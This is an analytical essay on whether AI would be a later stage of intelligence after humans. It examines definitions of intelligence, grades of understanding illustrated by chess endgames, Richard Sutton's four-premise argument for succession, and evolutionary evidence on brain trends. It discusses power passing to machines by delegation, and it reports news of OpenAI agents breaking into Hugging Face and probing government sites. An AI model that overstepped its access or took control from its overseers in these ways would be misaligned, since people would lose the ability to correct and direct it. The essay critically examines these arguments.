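# AI as a Later Stage of Intelligence, and Whether Humans Could Understand a Higher One

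## What counts as a higher intelligence, and what counts as understanding it

Some thinkers hold that artificial intelligence (AI) is the next stage in a long rise in intelligence, from simple living things through animals with brains to humans. Many of them expect a *succession*, in which most power and resources pass from present-day humans to AI systems, or to humans with mental abilities enhanced by technology. Will machines surpass people in intelligence roughly as people surpass other animals, and would they continue anything that came before them? How much of such a mind could people understand?

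What it would mean for AI to be a later stage of intelligence depends on whether humans could understand it. If people could follow the reasoning of a more capable successor, they could look for its mistakes, object to its plans and learn from it. If they couldn't, they would have to judge it by its results, and some results arrive too late to be useful. Writers on the subject use both "higher" and "understand" to mean several things at once, so the words need definite meanings before evidence can help answer either question.

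### A definition that covers machines

IQ tests are little help because an IQ score only places a person relative to a group of other people. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted an absolute measure that would work for a fly, a person or a program. They reviewed psychologists' definitions, which repeatedly described an individual that has a goal, deals with surroundings it doesn't fully know, and learns. They condensed these elements into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that perceives and acts. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), which compares rival definitions, still includes theirs among the main candidates.

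They also gave it a mathematical form:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent is π, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, with total reward capped at 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. *K*(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves that environment's weight in the sum. Simple environments therefore count most, which favours agents that prefer simple explanations. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure, because chess is one environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue earns next to nothing in the rest. It scores lower than a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

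No program can compute *K*, so the formula serves as a definition and can't directly grade a real system. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) offers a substitute for that purpose. The formula puts no limit on how the agent works inside. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as planning and abstraction, and they allow that other capacities, including some that humans lack, could produce the same effect. So a system could rank far above people by using methods that no person would recognise.

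In *Defining Intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017) prefers a definition that accounts for a machine's limits. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite set of programs, and one of them, or a few equally good ones, does best in a given class of environments. Russell calls such a program *bounded optimal*. Engineers can aim for bounded optimality because some program achieves it, but it ranks only programs that could run on the same machine. Legg and Hutter's definition is better suited to comparing a brain with something very unlike a brain. Here, *higher intelligence* means a system that achieves goals clearly better than any human across nearly all intellectual tasks.

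### Three ways of being ahead

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could meet that standard, and the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises them.

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year of human thinking in under nine hours. Hardware could allow speedups this large or much larger. By Bostrom's figures, electronic components can be ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster.

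A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together. Companies, governments and academic fields are weak versions of it. It does best on work that can be divided into parts, and it tends to be slow as a whole. When somebody steals chewing gum from a shop, the company responds at the speed of one employee, and any help from the wider organisation comes from procedures written months earlier.

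A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at all. Bostrom compares the gap between it and humans to the gap between humans and other animals, which extra time doesn't close. For example, a squirrel would not learn algebra even if it had a thousand years.

Fast, collective and higher-quality minds raise different problems for anyone trying to keep up. People could read a fast mind's records afterwards, though too late to object. One day of work at a thousand times human speed would take a single reader nearly three years, but many readers could divide it up or read only the parts that matter. With a collective, each contribution may be easy to understand while nobody understands the whole, as already happens in large organisations. A mind of higher quality is the hardest case, because people might not understand it however long they had. Some philosophers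 argue that every kind of mind has truths it can never grasp (*cognitive closure*).

A person with pencil, paper and enough time can carry out the steps of any computer program. This doesn't show that a digital mind of higher quality is only a very fast one, because someone could work through billions of lines of arithmetic and get the right answer with no idea what it was about. Bostrom also thinks that each kind of superintelligence could eventually build the others, in which case a successor that people could at first follow slowly might later produce one that they couldn't.

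### Whether there is a scale at all

All of this assumes that minds can be ranked as higher or lower. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, denied it in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017). He argued that intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale. Zoologists have no measure that would rank an octopus, a parrot, a horse and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could, and a pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly compared the ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, with fish below reptiles and humans at the top, and rejected both. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

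He also argued from engineering that designers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist, and "no one entity will do all we do better". He pointed out that two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class outdo people physically, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

Kelly's conclusion that "smarter than humans" has no meaning is hard to reconcile with the prediction that no entity will be better at everything humans do. The prediction would make no sense if the phrase had no meaning. It does make sense, but it may be wrong. The trade-off argument doesn't show that it's right, because a system could be worse than the best specialist program at each task and still be better than every human at all of them. It could also use specialist programs as tools, as people use calculators.

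Stuart Russell replied to Kelly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He argued that a machine could exceed humans on every relevant dimension, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's standard. Russell thinks the argument doesn't require even this. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, including for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees. That would not help the chimpanzees, which survive only because people allow it.

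I think Russell's reply answers the charge of "meaningless", though he grants that nobody can rank all humans in strict order of intelligence and that comparing the Go program AlphaGo with Google's search engine makes no sense. A system that is at least as good as another on every ability and better on some ranks higher under any weighting of the abilities. If each system is better at something, the ranking depends on the weights. Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a single number only because they chose the weights, and Deep Blue's low score depends heavily on that choice. Russell makes a similar choice when he calls some abilities "relevant". In the chimpanzee case, these are the abilities that decide which species controls the other's future, which is closer to a measure of power than of thought.

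People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so many psychologists posit a general ability with more specialised ones below it. But this finding is about humans, and it doesn't show that a single scale fits every kind of intelligence. Legg and Hutter observe that a program made only of routines for standard IQ questions could earn a respectable score and be nearly useless at anything else. Machines may well be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others for a long time, which is why the definition of higher intelligence given above says "nearly all" tasks. How close current AI systems have come to meeting it has to be measured.

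### Four grades of understanding

"Understand" needs the same treatment. Chess endgames are a convenient example because machines already have complete knowledge of them. An endgame database covers every position with a given set of pieces and records how many moves the winning side needs to force checkmate. Programmers build it backwards, first marking the positions where Black is already mated, then those where White can mate in one move, then those where every Black reply leads to one of these, and so on. Such databases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, and one of the forced wins takes 549 moves.

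*Predicting* means saying in advance what the other mind will do or conclude. Anyone with a copy of the database can predict the next move of a chess program that plays from it, unless several moves are equally good. They don't need to know any chess strategy.

*Checking* is establishing that a result is correct. If the database gives a position as mate in two, there must be a White move after which every Black reply allows mate in one, and a simple program can test that entry by entry. In *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, the computer scientist Joe Hurd built databases inside a theorem prover, a program that accepts a conclusion only if every logical step is valid. This proved that the entries follow from the laws of chess, but it didn't explain any of them. His method solved all endgames with four pieces and no pawns. Such precautions are useful because errors have crept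 into endgame data over the years, as Hurd and Haworth documented in *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations*.

*Following* means going through the other mind's explanation step by step. A mate in two with king and queen against a lone king is easy to follow. White brings the king up, Black has two legal replies, and the queen gives mate after either. A player can replay the 549-move win and know that every move is right, but there is no explanation to follow, because the database stores distances to mate and no reasons. For long stretches even a strong player sees hardly any plan in it. A reader can also follow an explanation without checking it. They may find every step of an annotator's account of why White wins sensible and never notice a defence that the annotator missed.

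*Using* is applying a concept correctly to new cases. *A Database as a Second* describes a game at the 1992 Linares tournament that the grandmasters Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned when it could still lead to an endgame of two bishops against a knight. Timman prepared with published computer analysis of that endgame and won. This was an exception, since the same article notes that databases had otherwise had little effect on grandmaster play. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* recounts how Peter Leko, later a challenger for the world championship, worked out a winning endgame strategy in his head as a boy, lying in bed in the dark, and played it flawlessly against the computer the next morning. The story is only an anecdote from a chess-software publisher, but it illustrates the grade well. Leko could win without being able to say which of several good moves the computer would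 have picked, and a player who prepares as Timman did can win while taking the published data on trust.

So the grades don't come in a fixed order, and "humans could never understand a higher intelligence" is four separate claims. In the longest endgames, people already have predicting and checking, with the help of machines, but they lack following and mostly lack using. Which grade matters depends on the purpose. Checking may be enough for somebody who wants a safe bridge from a machine engineer, but somebody who hopes that human science will keep growing needs using.

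### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who describe AI as the next stage of intelligence tend to claim that AI will exceed humans, that this continues an older trend, and that it would be good. The disagreement between Kelly and Russell shows that these claims can be held separately. Russell expects machines to surpass people unless something stops the research, and he warns that this could be catastrophic. Kelly doubts that any machine will surpass people in every respect, but he welcomes AI and regards its alien way of thinking as its chief asset.

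Engineers could build a higher intelligence as a one-off, whether or not mental ability has risen over the history of life. A long rise in mental ability could also end with brains. Anyone who claims there is a trend also has to say what is rising. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

Whether the outcome would be good is a separate question. The main argument here is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, the thesis that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Russell, who traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume, gives the example of a self-driving car. Making it a better driver won't make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society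 in pursuit of its assigned goals would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell answers that it might understand this and still have no reason to care, because avoiding those problems isn't one of its goals. Under the thesis, being more intelligent does not imply being better. But the thesis concerns only what is possible, so it can't be used to predict which goals the systems that companies actually build will have.

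## The argument that machines will succeed humans

The prediction that machines will take over from people is older than the computer. Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, made it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* was published. In 1860, the botanist Asa Gray had compared the evolution of living things with that of technology, perhaps the first to do so in print, according to the history *Babbage Meets Darwin*. Butler went further and asked what would replace humans.

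Butler traced machines from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* and remarked that they had changed far faster than animals or plants. He suggested that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes living things. His example of a vestigial organ was the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which had once been a broad foot that kept hot pipes from marking the table. He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to be kind, since they would depend on humans to feed, repair and reproduce them. Yet he finished by demanding "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. It's hard to tell how far he was joking, but his last remark is serious, because people could lose control simply by depending on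 machines, even if no machine wanted control.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988), and again in *The Universal Robot* (1991), that machines could inherit human culture. People inherit both genes and culture, which passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and lately machines. So far culture has needed human bodies to carry it, but Moravec argued that it will be able to go on without human biology once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. The machines would be "children of our minds", with human skills and values but no human genes, so they might in a sense continue humanity and not just replace it. Moravec imagined people living on a nature reserve paid for by industry in space, while their machine descendants explained new discoveries to them in baby talk. Anyone who disliked the prospect could have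 a surgeon transfer their mind to a computer. Such hopes persist. In *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026), Laura Spinney retells an AI researcher's account of a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests that they were the last generation who would need to think about procreating biologically.

James Lovelock is best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things help to regulate the Earth's climate. He published *Novacene* in 2019, the year he turned 100, and the magazine Nautilus printed an adapted extract as *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020). Lovelock gave succession a cosmic purpose. He argued that the universe has begun to understand itself through humans, and that "cyborgs", by which he meant wholly engineered beings, will carry on the work. He told BBC Science Focus that they would think about 10,000 times faster than people,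 roughly the difference between people and plants. He suspected that humans could no more understand the cyborgs' world than a dog can understand ours. He wasn't afraid of them, because they would, at least initially, need living things to keep the planet cool. But this gives them a much weaker reason to preserve people, who have mostly been warming the planet, than to preserve forests and algae.

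Other versions, including those of the statistician I. J. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, start from how fast machines improve. Butler, Moravec and Lovelock describe a process and leave the reader to infer the conclusion. The computer scientist Richard Sutton instead gives separate premises, which a critic can reject individually.

### Sutton's four premises

Sutton, of the University of Alberta, won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program finds out by trial and error which actions bring reward. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about succession in September 2025, in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. Sutton gave four premises:

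1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concluded that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". Including augmented humans makes the conclusion much easier to defend, because it would count as succession even if people linked their brains to computers and stayed in charge. Patel accepted all four premises and the conclusion, so the two men disagreed only about how to feel about succession.

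Sutton then placed this succession in the history of the universe, which he divided into four great stages. Dust gathers into stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. People, like plants and animals, are replicators, and parents can produce a child without knowing how a mind works. Sutton argued that engineers who design an intelligence do know how it works, so they can change it in more ways and at different speeds. Their AI systems will design further AI systems, and replication may eventually stop. He called this a major transition, a phrase biologists use more narrowly. Lovelock also welcomed succession but held nearly the opposite view of how it would happen, expecting cyborgs to arise by Darwinian evolution just as people did.

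The way Sutton wants to build AI fits badly with the idea that designers understand their designs. In his essay "The Bitter Lesson" he argued that methods that learn using ever more computation beat methods that rely on knowledge researchers put in. In a May 2026 lecture at MIT he described an agent with nothing specific to the world built into it, and guessed that its core might take about five pages of code, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). A person could understand that code without understanding what the agent had come to believe after years of experience, just as someone can know how neurons change their connections without knowing what a physicist is thinking. If designing something requires understanding the result, such an agent would not be fully designed.

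### Could humanity agree to stop?

Sutton needs the premise about disunity to rule out the possibility that people will agree not to build a higher intelligence, or to keep it from gaining power.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced systems. He proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, although his company, Meta, had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse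 AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

OpenAI had already stopped some of its own work. It paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September it paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). So a leading company can stop, at least for a while. But OpenAI's decisions didn't bind its competitors, and competition makes Sutton's premise plausible. In February Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor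 reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

Governments have acted too. On 25 September the United States announced a channel to China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on "super intelligence", according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Four days later President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and external auditors, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). That day Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). In early October he named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's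 *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (October 2026).

None of this amounts to a body that could stop AI development everywhere, so Sutton is right about the present. But his conclusion requires that no effective arrangement will ever exist, or that none will last. People also don't have to agree on everything to exercise restraint on one matter. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments that agreed on little else phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. AI is a harder case because whoever breaks the agreement could gain far more. A ban would also have to hold indefinitely, and a single lapse might end it. Permanent restraint therefore looks unlikely, but not impossible.

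Sutton also doesn't want restraint to succeed. In a 2025 keynote, he objected to letters asking for a pause and to limits on computing power, and called for decentralised cooperation instead, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that he urged an audience in Singapore to resist calls for central control because central authorities might abuse their power and become authoritarian. The worry is reasonable, but someone who was sure that humanity could never coordinate would have little reason to campaign against coordination.

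### Building it, and going further

Sutton is confident that researchers will work out intelligence, but less sure when. BetaKit reports that he had put the chance of something resembling human-level general AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. At MIT he said that reliable continual learning, the ability to keep learning without losing what one already knows, had been needed for 40 years and that "we don't have it yet". Delays don't count against the premise, which is only that researchers will succeed "eventually".

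There is good reason to accept at least a weaker version of this argument. Brains are physical systems that evolution produced without understanding anything, so researchers may not need to understand intelligence to build it. A critic could reply that brains do something no machine can do, or that a disaster may end the research first. Sutton came close to granting the second possibility when he discussed the future of AI with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google at a 2023 conference in Toronto. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* lists among their points of agreement that history is full of unforeseen downturns and that individual decisions can matter, which is hard to reconcile with calling the outcome "inevitable".

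Once machines reach human level, nothing obvious would keep them from surpassing it. Engineers could run the same program faster or make more copies of it. Patel gave the example of Go, where the program AlphaGo beat every human player and its successor AlphaZero would beat AlphaGo every time. Researchers might still choose to stop at human level, or governments might make them, so the premise that they won't stop depends heavily on the premise about disunity.

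### Does intelligence bring power?

Between species, greater intelligence does seem to bring power. Russell's example of chimpanzees, which survive because people allow it, is hard to argue with. At the Toronto conference, Agüera y Arcas objected that there are "virtually zero instances" in the historical record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This reply is weak because people wiped out the moa and the dodo, and because the premise concerns power, which a species can lose entirely and still survive.

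It's less clear that individual intelligence put humans ahead. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who points out that nobody could work out alone how to live by hunting seals in the Arctic. A hunter has to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. Each generation copies its elders and perhaps improves a step or two. If Henrich is right, humans owe much of their power over other animals to knowledge accumulated by many people. Sutton accepted this account but considered learning from others a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with squirrels. Even if it is a small part of the mind, it matters a great deal for power, because an ability that squirrels share can't explain humans' advantage over them.

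AI systems might accumulate knowledge far faster than people because they can copy it directly. An AI system could send out copies of itself to learn different things and then merge what they learned into its own mind. Sutton thinks this could destroy the system instead of improving it, because viruses or hidden goals might come in with the knowledge. If so, very intelligent machines would have trouble trusting one another, and as a group they might gain less power than their abilities suggest.

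Among humans, intelligence is even more loosely linked to power. Sutton remarked that most of humanity has no influence over who controls atomic bombs, and that is true of most clever people too. President Harry Truman, not the physicists who designed the first bombs, decided to use them. Power depends on offices, votes, property rights and armies. Intelligence helps people obtain these, but so do wealth, family and luck.

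Such institutions work partly because no individual is vastly more capable than everyone else together, so people of ordinary ability can enforce the rules against a genius. They might not be able to enforce them against a higher intelligence. On the other hand, people already run the institutions, and AI systems start out as property, so these systems should at first add to the power of the companies and states that own them. Moravec expected machines eventually to run the companies and do the research. People could then remain the legal owners but lose control of decisions because they couldn't follow the reasons behind them. Power would pass to machines by delegation, much as Butler feared, without anyone breaking a law. Governments could slow this down by requiring a person to approve certain decisions, but the approval would be useful only to the extent that the person could check what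 the machine proposed.

Sutton's claim that the most intelligent things gain power also doesn't imply that they gain most of it. Humans and machines could both become more powerful as total power grew, or the machines' share could level off. Succession requires their share to grow past half.

### From inevitable to welcome

Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, but he has been less careful at other times. In the abstract of *The future of AI* (2026), a talk he gave that February, he suggested seeing AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and concluded that people should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. Inevitability doesn't support that conclusion, since an inevitable earthquake would give people a reason to prepare for it but no reason to be proud of it.

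The biologist T. H. Huxley attacked a similar inference in *Evolution and Ethics*, a lecture of 1893. Some of his contemporaries held that because the struggle for existence had improved plants and animals, it would improve human society too. Huxley blamed the phrase "survival of the fittest", since "fittest" sounds like "best" but means only "best suited to the conditions". If the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, the fittest survivors there might be lichens and microscopic algae. Evolution can explain the origins of both the thief and the philanthropist, but that explanation gives no reason to prefer the philanthropist. Huxley concluded that societies make moral progress by combating the "cosmic process", and that they should aim at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive".

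Critics answered that morality had evolved too. A writer in The Spectator argued in May 1893 that evolution was as much at work in moral laws as in the beak and wing of the falcon. The philosopher John Dewey, in an 1898 essay also titled *Evolution and Ethics*, pointed to places in the lecture where Huxley seemed not to treat ethics and nature as completely opposed. But Huxley had already granted that moral feelings evolved. He argued that immoral feelings had evolved as well, so their evolutionary origin gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

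The same objection applies to Sutton's four stages. Planets came after stars, but that doesn't make them better. A designed intelligence might be better than a human one, but anyone who claims this has to say by what standard. Sutton invites people to take "the point of view of the universe", but as far as anyone knows the universe has no preferences.

### The case for a worthy successor

Sutton has better arguments for welcoming succession than that it is a later stage in a sequence. He told Patel that people can choose to regard AI systems as their offspring and celebrate the systems' achievements. He also warned against the entitled feeling that, because humans were here first, the future should always suit them. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", so he sees less to lose from change than a contented person would. In Toronto he had argued that it would be unethical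 to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that AI systems and people could live together despite having different goals, as people already do.

Daniel Faggella, the founder of Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, defends only some kinds of successor. In *Joscha Bach*, an episode of his "Worthy Successor" podcast series, he describes the subject as posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Moravec had used the phrase "worthy successor" in 1991. A defender of this view can argue that people matter because of what they can do and feel, not because of their species. A machine that could think, feel and care much more than any human would then matter at least as much. Preferring a human to it just for being human would be a kind of prejudice. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of this in 2015, calling him a speciesist.

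Patel didn't think kinship was enough. The Nazis were human, he said, and people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be alarmed at handing power to them. He didn't think dissatisfaction with the present was enough either. A Russian in the 1900s might have wanted change, but would have been wise to ask what kind before supporting the Bolsheviks. Patel suggested that people treat AI as good parents treat their children, whose careers they don't fully plan but whom they try to teach honesty and a refusal to take part in harm. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel thought there weren't, but said parents manage to bring up children without them. Sutton then added the condition that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people.

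Succession can't easily be both voluntary and inevitable. If people are free to refuse it, it may not happen, and if it will happen whatever they choose, it isn't voluntary for those who refuse. Sutton could answer that it will happen through many small free choices, as one person after another hands over a task. But people can freely make each of those choices without anyone choosing the result.

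Faggella's condition has a different problem. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that great intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, so somebody would have to judge whether a particular successor was worthy. If Lovelock was right that people will understand cyborgs about as well as dogs understand people, humans are poorly placed to judge. A dog can tell whether its owner is kind to it, but not whether the owner is fit to govern a country. And even if people established that an AI system deserved great moral concern, they could give it rights without giving it control.

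Each side also has a theory about the other's motives. Jan Kulveit argued in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that ideas presenting human replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable will spread because they relieve the pain of thinking about AI's progress and risks. Sutton told a Shanghai conference that certain organisations and people stoke the fear of AI and benefit from it, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). He has a stake of his own as a co-founder of Oak Lab, a venture introduced in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The belief that humans will always be in charge is also comforting. Comfort and self-interest are reasons to examine an argument more closely, but they don't make it false.

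### What premises can prove without data

The main virtue of Sutton's argument is that anyone who denies that succession is coming has to say which premise is false, or where the conclusion fails to follow. But four premises that are each fairly likely may not be likely to all be true. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Sutton's premises depend on one another, so the chance can be anywhere from 60 to 90 per cent. At 80 per cent each, the range is 20 to 80 per cent. Succession might still come about in some other way, so these figures measure only how much support the argument gives it. Sutton described his premises as "sure to happen", but one would need to be almost certain of every premise to say the same of succession on the basis of this argument.

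The argument also has no dates in it, so another century without succession wouldn't refute it. Moravec gave dates, so his forecasts can be checked. In 1988 he expected machines to match humans within forty years, and in 1991 he expected a first generation of general-purpose robots, with about the brain power of a reptile, between roughly 2000 and 2010. Sutton's claim that intelligence brings power can't be tested on future machines yet, but biologists can look at whether large-brained lineages have prospered more than small-brained ones.

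## What evolutionary biology says about trends, stages and machines

If life has been rising towards intelligence, the record should show brains growing over time and large-brained lineages prospering. Fossils don't preserve thought, so palaeontologists measure the insides of skulls. Big animals tend to have big brains whatever they do with them, so the psychologist Harry Jerison compared each animal's brain with the one expected in a typical mammal of the same weight. His *encephalization quotient*, or EQ, is

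$$EQ = \frac{\text{brain mass}}{0.12 \times (\text{body mass})^{2/3}}$$

with both masses in grams. For a person who weighs 65 kilograms, the expected brain weighs about 194 grams. The actual brain weighs about 1,350, so the person scores about 7. Bottlenose dolphins score about 4, chimpanzees about 2.5, cats about 1 and rats about 0.4.

### Have brains been growing?

Brains grew larger on the line that led to humans. *Australopithecus afarensis*, which walked upright in East Africa more than three million years ago, had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres, a third of the modern size. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* describes human evolution as a series of leaps that come faster and faster, and raises the question of what would happen if machines could simulate human thought. But brains didn't grow this way in every branch of the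 human family. *Homo naledi* was living in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago, around the time of the earliest known *Homo sapiens*, with a brain of roughly 465 to 610 cubic centimetres.

In other mammals, relative brain size has grown in bursts, with long pauses and some reversals. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues scanned the skulls of mammals that lived after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, and reported in *Brawn before Brains in Placental Mammals after the End-Cretaceous Extinction* (2022) that bodies at first grew faster than brains, so relative brain size fell. Lori Marino, Daniel McShea and Mark Uhen traced whale brain size over 47 million years in *Origin and Evolution of Large Brains in Toothed Whales* (2004) and found two main increases, the second complete by 15 million years ago. For most of the time since then, dolphins, not our ancestors, had the largest brains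 for their size. Some bats have evolved smaller brains.

EQ is also a poor measure of intelligence. Capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than gorillas, although great apes generally do better on problem-solving tests. In 2007, Robert Deaner and colleagues compared such tests across primates and found that absolute brain size predicted the results better than EQ did. But brain size fails in other comparisons, since an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's. The number of neurons may matter more than weight. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, less than a third as much as a capuchin's, but its forebrain has roughly as many neurons as a capuchin's cortex. Fossil skulls don't record neuron counts, so nobody can use them to correct the old figures for extinct species.

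Living animals provide better evidence, and they show that complex cognition arose more than once. Apes and crows both use tools and solve unfamiliar puzzles, but their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago. Octopuses use tools too, and their last common ancestor with mammals was presumably a tiny marine worm, as Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) note in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. So intelligence can't have depended on one accident in one lineage, and some ways of life must favor it. But most lineages, including nearly all the octopus's relatives among the snails and clams, never evolved complex cognition.

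It is also not obvious that intelligence helps lineages last. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), David Klotz notes that the human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its resting energy. Horseshoe crabs, a whole group of species, have lasted more than 450 million years without a comparable brain, about 1,500 times as long as the single species *Homo sapiens*. Primates are a fairer comparison, since they are also a group, and they have lasted tens of millions of years. On the other side, Klotz reports that bird species with relatively large brains have lower death rates in the wild. Intelligence seems to be one of several strategies that work, though it uses a lot of energy.

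### Why a maximum can rise with nothing pushing it

The most intelligent animal alive today is far more intelligent than anything alive 600 million years ago. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained such rises without assuming that evolution favours them. The first living things were about as simple as life can be, so their descendants could become more complex but hardly any simpler. If lineages then change at random, a few will end up much more complex. Gould compared this to a drunkard staggering along a pavement between a wall and a gutter, who ends up in the gutter only because the wall stops him on the other side. Biologists call this a *passive trend*, as opposed to a *driven* one, in which increases are more likely than decreases throughout.

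Suppose 1,000 lineages start at zero. At each step every lineage moves one unit up or down with equal chance, except that a lineage at zero can only move up. After *n* steps the median lineage is at about 0.67√*n* and the highest at about 3.4√*n*. Between 2,500 and 10,000 steps, the median therefore rises from about 34 to 67 and the highest from about 170 to 340, though nothing favours increase. After 10,000 steps more than 80 lineages are still within ten units of zero, much as bacteria still make up most of life.

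Somebody who watched only the maximum would see it climb 170 units in 7,500 steps and might expect another 170 in the next 7,500. The actual gain would be about 110, and the next doubling would take 30,000 steps. Predictions about a particular lineage would be even less accurate. The lineage that led with 170 has no tendency to keep rising, and its chance of being at 340 or higher 7,500 steps later is about 2.5 per cent. So if intelligence has risen passively, its past rise gives no reason to expect the next advance to come from humans or from anything they make. The physicist David Wolpert extrapolates from the history of minds when he asks what later minds might conceive. Anyone who does this needs some reason besides the rise itself.

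McShea described three ways to tell the two kinds of trend apart in *Mechanisms of Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (1994):

- **The minimum.** In a driven trend the lowest value usually rises with the rest. In a passive one it stays near the floor.
- **Ancestors and descendants.** A driven trend produces more increases than decreases when biologists compare species with their own ancestors.
- **Groups far from the floor.** If a group's founder was well above the floor, a passive process spreads its descendants evenly in both directions. A driven one skews them upwards.

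Even a slight drive makes a large difference. If 51 per cent of steps in the example went up and 49 per cent down, the median after 10,000 steps would be about 220 instead of 67.

The trend in the complexity of life as a whole looks passive by the first test, because bacteria have remained simple and abundant. This isn't conclusive, because simple organisms might persist in roles that nothing more complex can fill, even if most other lineages were under pressure to become more complex. When McShea applied the second test to the backbones of several groups of mammals in 1993, he found no bias towards complexity. The tests can detect a drive, however. John Alroy found in 1998 that new species of North American fossil mammals were on average about 9 per cent heavier than older species of the same genus. Primate brains may be another case. Stephen Montgomery and colleagues reconstructed their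 history in 2010 and found growth in all the major branches, with shrinkage in a few lineages. A trend can therefore be driven in one group of animals even when the record of life as a whole looks passive.

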